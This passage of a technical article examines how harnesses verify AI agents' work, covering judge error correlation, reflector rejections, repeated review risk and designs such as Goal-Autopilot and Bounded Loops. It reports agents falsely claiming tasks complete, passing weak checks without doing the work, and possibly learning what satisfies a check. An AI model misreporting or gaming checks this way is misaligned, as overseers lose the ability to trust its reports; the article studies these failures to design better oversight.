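Models from different companies can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

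Evidence from judges of agent work looks more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked agents' work against lists of criteria. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

A low overlap does not prove that the errors are independent. Suppose overlap means the errors that two judges share as a proportion of all the errors that either makes. Two judges with independent errors would then overlap by about 8% if each erred on 15% of criteria, and by about 18% if each erred on 30%. Whether 16–21% is more than would be expected by chance depends on how often the judges were wrong.

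Combining checkers that make different errors also does not guarantee a correct verdict. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), three models wrote programs to check whether an agent had changed a user's location without changing the name or email. GPT-5.6 Sol's program could not read the profile format and rejected all six correct cases. Claude Opus 4.8's program accepted all six, but it accepted 12 of 18 wrong cases too because it did not properly check the name and email. Kimi K3's program accepted only two wrong cases. A harness that required approval from both GPT's and Claude's programs would have rejected every correct case.

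Requiring several models to agree makes more sense when a false acceptance would do more harm. *Viva La Vida* (2026) used critics from different models to check attempted proofs of an open mathematical problem. With a single verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times, but the problem remains unsolved. However, there were only 12 verifications, and technical failures that counted as rejections also blocked some approvals. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on seven reasoning benchmarks, consensus among several models picked correct answers more often than a single model checking its own answers. Because this compares a group with a single model, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the models' different training.

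Giving a reflector better evidence may help more than using a different model. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had six reviewers judge whether coding agents had fixed software faults. Larger reviewers were not consistently better. When given the official test results, five of the six caught more of the faulty work and rejected good work less often, and two judged all 122 cases correctly. A reflector in ordinary use has no official tests, but for the closed order, a carrier's scan could provide similar evidence to a reflector of any model family that checked for it.

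## After the verdict: repair, repeated review and stopping

If the reflector finds that order 1182 is still open, it rejects the report and the harness returns the work to the worker. Whether this leads to a repair depends a good deal on what the rejection contains.

### What a rejection should contain

Besides the failed condition and the result that shows it, a useful rejection gives the query that the reflector ran. If the worker could do harm by repeating a step, the rejection should also warn against it. For order 1182 it might look like this:

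- *Failed condition:* the status of order 1182 is "cancelled".
- *Query:* order record 1182 in the main database, read at 14:05.
- *Result:* status "open".
- *Do not repeat:* one refund of $245 to the customer's card is already pending.

Given the reflector's query and the time it ran, the worker can run the query again. If the result is now "cancelled", either someone has cancelled the order since 14:05 or one of the two agents is reading an outdated copy. If the worker receives only "incomplete", it can't detect a false rejection and may redo finished work.

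The rejection leaves out why the worker never cancelled the order. The reflector could only guess at the reason, and if the harness stores a wrong guess, that guess can mislead the worker for many attempts.

#### Wrong explanations stored as memory

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found this problem in old logs of Reflexion, whose agent reads its own notes on earlier failures. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. It wrote notes on 50 of them. On 16 of these 50, at least half the notes after the first were near copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 notes named the object the task was about. One task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 notes on it were about a tomato and a microwave, although the harness showed the agent the correct task at the start of every attempt.

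To test whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, erasing the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, which had taken it seven and eight attempts with its notes. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts, so bad notes cannot fully explain the failures on those tasks.

They then had a program pick out the failed actions and the simulator's reply ("Nothing happens") and add them to the prompt for the next note. The share of notes that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. Some of this improvement came directly from the new prompt, which repeated the task description and listed failed actions that often included the object's name. The average share of near copies fell from 64% to 10%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. Without this help, GPT-4o mini named the right object in all its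 notes and solved two. Quoting the evidence can keep a worker on the right task, but it doesn't give the worker an ability it lacks.

Repetitive notes were also less common when the agent received specific feedback. They affected 17% of the programming problems, where the agent saw which test had failed, and 32% of the ALFWorld tasks, where it learned only that it had failed. The two kinds of task differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that specific feedback reduces repetition.

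A harness that keeps notes between attempts should store the failed condition, the query and the result, and label any explanation as a guess.

### When to check

A reflector can check after each action, after each part of the task, or only at the end. Each choice misses something.

| Time of check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| After each action | A failed or partial change, before later steps build on it | Actions that the worker never takes |
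| After each subtask | An unmet condition in one part of the work | Parts missing from the plan, and conflicts between parts |
| At the end | Missing parts, and changes that something has since undone | The chance to prevent harm that is already done |

On order 1182, a check after each action would read the refund record as soon as the worker had sent the refund request. It would not run for the cancellation, because the worker never attempted it. A check at the end against the shop's request would find the order still open. But if the worker had refunded $2,450 instead of $245, both checks would come too late to stop the refund request, so a payment needs a check before the worker sends it.

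Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects correct work 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a run with 20 correct steps, each checked once, has a 64% chance of at least one false rejection (1 − 0.95²⁰). Checks after single actions should therefore be simple and reliable, such as reading back a record the worker has just written.

Agents left to themselves tend to check their work late. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 193 runs on 45 command-line tasks, covering three models and three harnesses. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the agents' output into duties such as planning, acting and verifying. Verifying took up at most 14% of the output. It was almost absent at the start of a run and peaked in the last part, when little time remained for repairs.

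Runs with more checking succeeded more often. When Shen and colleagues divided the runs into three equal groups by the share of output spent on checking, 36% of runs in the lowest group passed the official tests, compared with 74% in the highest. Every run that passed included some checking. This does not prove that checking caused the success, because an agent that gets stuck has nothing finished to check, and each group mixes runs from different models and harnesses.

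Shen and colleagues also built GAD, a system that can check work earlier. An agent may divide its task into subtasks, each with its own acceptance conditions. When the agent reports that a subtask is ready, the harness runs any executable checks, and then a model in a fresh context reviews the evidence for each condition. If the subtask fails, the agent gets the failed check or the reviewer's comments and keeps working. After all the subtasks pass, the combined result must still pass a check against the original instruction. This check would catch a plan for order 1182 that left out the cancellation.

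With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAD solved 71.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 57.3% for the best single agent. With Qwen3.7-Plus, GAD solved 64.0% and the best single agent 56.2%. Subtask checks cannot explain most of the gain with Qwen, because GAD solved seven more tasks than the single agent but divided only two of the 89 into subtasks. The final check may have helped, but Shen and colleagues did not test the effect of the checks separately.

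### The risk of repeated submission

After a rejection, the worker submits again. Extra rounds of review can raise the number of tasks solved, as the trials with several critics showed, but they also give wrong work more chances to pass. Suppose each review accepts wrong work with probability *f*, the reviews are independent, and the worker submits work that is still wrong *m* times. The probability that at least one review accepts it is

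1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

With *f* = 0.2, this probability is 0.20 for one submission, 0.59 for four (1 − 0.8⁴) and 0.89 for ten. If 70% of the worker's claims are true and it never repairs the work behind the false ones, allowing four submissions instead of one lowers the share of accepted claims that are true from about 92% to 80%. *Bounded Loops* uses the same formula to argue that a reliability figure means little without the number of attempts allowed.

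A stricter rule is to accept work only if two reviewers pass it. If they are independent, the probability of accepting wrong work falls from 0.2 to 0.2² = 0.04. The probability of accepting correct work also falls, from 0.95 to 0.95² ≈ 0.90, so false rejections roughly double. With both rules combined, using two reviewers in each of four rounds, wrong work has a 15% chance of passing (1 − 0.96⁴).

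Reviewers who share a model or a source of evidence are not independent. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that, with probability *ρ*, all the reviews of a piece of work return the same verdict, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two verdicts is then *ρ*. If a single review accepts the work with probability *p*, two reviewers both accept it with probability

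*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*p*²

The table applies this model to both rules.

| Rule | Work | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of four reviews accepts | Wrong | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Any of four reviews accepts | Correct | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Both of two reviews accept | Wrong | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Both of two reviews accept | Correct | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Correlation between verdicts makes repeated submission less dangerous, because a reviewer that rejected the work once will probably reject it again. It also makes a second reviewer less useful. At *ρ* = 0.5, wrong work passes two reviewers three times as often as it would if they were independent.

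The formula for repeated submission also treats every attempt alike, but a worker usually changes something after a rejection, which may fix the problem or merely hide it. *Bounded Loops* suggests that false acceptance may become more likely with each attempt because the worker learns what satisfies the check, but it does not measure this.

A harness can limit the risk by refusing to review unchanged work again and by starting each new review with the condition that failed last time. On order 1182, the reflector would read the order record first and could not accept the work while the status was still "open". If an ordinary program can test the condition, the harness can also require both the program and the reflector to pass the work. Adding a model's verdict in this way can increase false rejection, but *Bounded Loops* shows that it can never increase false acceptance on a given piece of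 work, however bad the model is, because the program must still pass the work.

### Taking the decision to finish away from the worker

Two designs from 2026 prevent the worker from declaring its own task finished. They differ in how much the word "done" then guarantees.

#### Goal-Autopilot

In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a model turns the goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. The harness keeps the plan and its progress in a file and repeatedly starts a fresh worker session to do one piece of work. It moves to the next step only if the current step's check has run and returned true, and it marks the task "done" only after every step has passed. If the worker runs out of retries, the harness stops and records the failure.

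Deng proves that a task marked "done" really is complete, under three assumptions:

- A check returns true only if its condition holds.
- The harness has no way to reach "done" without running the checks.
- The conditions together imply the goal.

The proof follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the guarantee depends on how well the plan covers the task. For order 1182, a plan that checked only the refund would satisfy the first two assumptions, and the harness could mark the task "done" while the order was still open.

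Similar errors occurred in early tests. One model turned a request for a file called hello.py into checks for "hellopy.py". Another task required the program to reject five kinds of unsafe file path, but the model wrote a single check that the program raised an error. The worker passed these checks without completing the tasks. Deng then added an auditor that compares the plan with the request before the worker starts. In the auditor, a short script looks for missing file names and requirements, and a model looks for gaps in meaning.

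Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with Reflexion and with StateFlow, which also follows a plan of steps but can finish without passing the checks. Each system ran 1,050 times across 20 small programming tasks and 50 real software faults from SWE-bench Lite. Deng's overall table lists 85 true successes for Goal-Autopilot, but the total and the separate results for the two groups of tasks are consistent only with 80, so the table below uses 80.

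| Result | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| False successes | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Runs that did not claim success | 960 | 873 | 494 |
| False successes among all runs | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| False successes among claims of success | 11% | 48% | 47% |

Goal-Autopilot made few false claims largely because it attempted few tasks. Its auditor blocked 866 of the 1,050 runs before the worker had done anything. Deng attributes Goal-Autopilot's advantage over StateFlow to the rule that checks must run and pass, but StateFlow had no such auditor, so the comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the auditor's.

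On the software faults, Goal-Autopilot claimed success in 5 of 750 runs, and all 5 claims were false. On the small tasks, 80 of its 85 claims were true, but its rate of false success was not clearly lower than StateFlow's. A person who gets an honest "not done" can take over, which is often better than receiving a broken program. But if the system reports "not done" on most tasks, that person has to do most of the work.

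#### Bounded Loops

*Bounded Loops* combines a worker, a check and a budget. The worker cannot edit the check, and the check does not read the worker's account of its work. The check returns one of three verdicts: "pass", "reject" or "cannot tell". If a file the worker was supposed to write is empty or damaged, the verdict must be "reject", since the worker can fix the file. If the check's own reference data is missing, the verdict is "cannot tell" and the run stops, because nothing the worker is allowed to do would help.

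The paper proves that the harness marks a task "done" only if its record contains a pass for every step. This guarantee is weaker than Deng's. It does not assume that the checks are correct, so it does not imply that the work is correct.

A second proof concerns stopping. A failed step may send work back to an earlier step, which then gets a new set of attempts. If step *v* may make at most *m*ᵥ attempts and the whole run may send work back at most *R* times, then

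total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) Σ *m*ᵥ

For three steps with four attempts each and *R* = 2, the limit is 36. The count *R* has to cover the whole run. If each step had its own count and the counts reset along with the attempts, two steps could send work back to each other forever. The proof assumes that every call to the worker or the check eventually ends and that no step is waiting for a person.

The budget can also limit tokens and time. The harness reserves part of the total time *W*, called *r*, for a written handover, so ordinary work must stop at *W* − *r*. A check that has started may still finish, which can extend the run beyond *W*. In the released software, a check may take as long as *W*, so a run can last up to 2*W*.

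An early version of the software checked the time limit only between attempts, so one run with a limit of 120 seconds continued for more than 300. The limits were also unrealistic. Most of the 69 supplied loops allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, but a real coding agent took a median of 48 seconds for a single turn. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a simple program that finished each attempt in less than a second.

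The researchers tested the checks by deliberately damaging finished work. They found and repaired 47 defects in the checks, after which the checks accepted none of 209 damaged pieces. They then left the checks unchanged and damaged the work in new ways, for example by deleting the text under a document's headings. This time the checks accepted 14 of 60 damaged pieces, or 23%. One was a data processing agreement with headings but no clauses.

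The earlier zero is weak evidence of quality because the researchers had repaired the checks using the same kinds of damage. The 23% is not an estimate for ordinary workers, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than deliberate damage. The paper does not compare its harness with others on the same tasks.

### Completion checks in coding products

OpenAI and Anthropic offer several ways to decide when a coding agent has finished. The table draws on OpenAI's *Follow a goal* for Codex and, for Claude, on Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, *Automate actions with hooks* and *Define outcomes*. A hook is a check or command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as when the agent tries to stop.

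| Feature | What decides | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, /goal command | The worker | Its own work and the tests that the user names |
| Claude Code, /goal command | A separate small model | The conversation only |
| Claude Code, command hook | A program | Whatever the program is able to check |
| Claude Code, agent hook (experimental) | A second agent | Files and the output of commands |
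| Claude Managed Agents, outcomes | A grader in its own context | The finished work and a list of criteria |

Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. OpenAI advises users to name the commands that will prove progress and say what should make Codex pause. A passing test is good evidence, but the worker still judges whether it is enough. *Bounded Loops* describes a similar arrangement in a harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026 and whose documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration".

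With the /goal command in Claude Code, a separate model reads the user's condition and the conversation after each turn. It classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the model's reason guides the worker's next turn. The model has no tools, so, like other judges that read only a transcript, it cannot check the work itself. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that the worker's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that finishes without an error.

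The agent hook comes closest to a reflector. It starts a second agent, which can read files and run commands for up to 50 turns before deciding whether the worker may stop. If the second agent refuses, the worker receives the reason and continues. Anthropic recommends command hooks for production work because agent hooks are still experimental. Hooks can also run before or after a tool call. To block a refund, a hook must run before the request, because one that runs afterwards cannot undo it.

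Anthropic's *Outcomes* describes a feature of Claude Managed Agents in which a grader checks the worker's output in a fresh context, without seeing the worker's reasoning. The grader scores each criterion separately and explains what passed and failed. The worker then revises, with three rounds by default and at most 20. By the formula for repeated submission, a high limit is safe only if the grader rarely accepts wrong work or the worker makes real repairs between rounds. The guide gives no error rates for the grader.

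### When to hand over to a person

A fixed number of rounds guarantees that the loop stops, but there are often good reasons to stop sooner:

- *The worker is making no progress.* If the same condition fails twice with the same result, a third identical rejection is unlikely to help. Claude Code returns control to the user if the worker answers the /goal evaluator for several turns without using a tool. *Bounded Loops* halts after a set number of attempts that change nothing.
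- *The reflector cannot tell.* The order system may be offline, or no available query may settle the question. Asking the worker for more repairs would treat missing evidence as a fault in the work.
- *The condition is impossible or contradictory.* Claude Code ends a goal that its evaluator judges impossible. The outcomes feature returns "failed" if, for example, the task description contradicts the criteria.
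- *Another attempt could do harm.* A worker should not repeat a payment while the result of the first is unknown, even if it has rounds left.

A person who takes over from the worker needs to see the unmet conditions, the latest query results, and a list of the actions the worker has taken. In Claude Managed Agents, the worker gets one more turn after the last permitted round, and the grader does not check it. The harness should therefore pass on the reflector's last verdict along with the worker's closing message.

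The worker might respond to the rejection by cancelling order 1182, and a new query would then return "cancelled". The refund would still be pending, so the harness should end the loop, report the refund as unsettled and schedule another query. If the bank declines the refund, someone at the shop can arrange another way to pay the customer. If the cancellation fails because the parcel has already left the warehouse, someone has to decide whether to recall the parcel or ask the customer to return it. The shop's original request doesn't cover that choice, so neither agent should make it.
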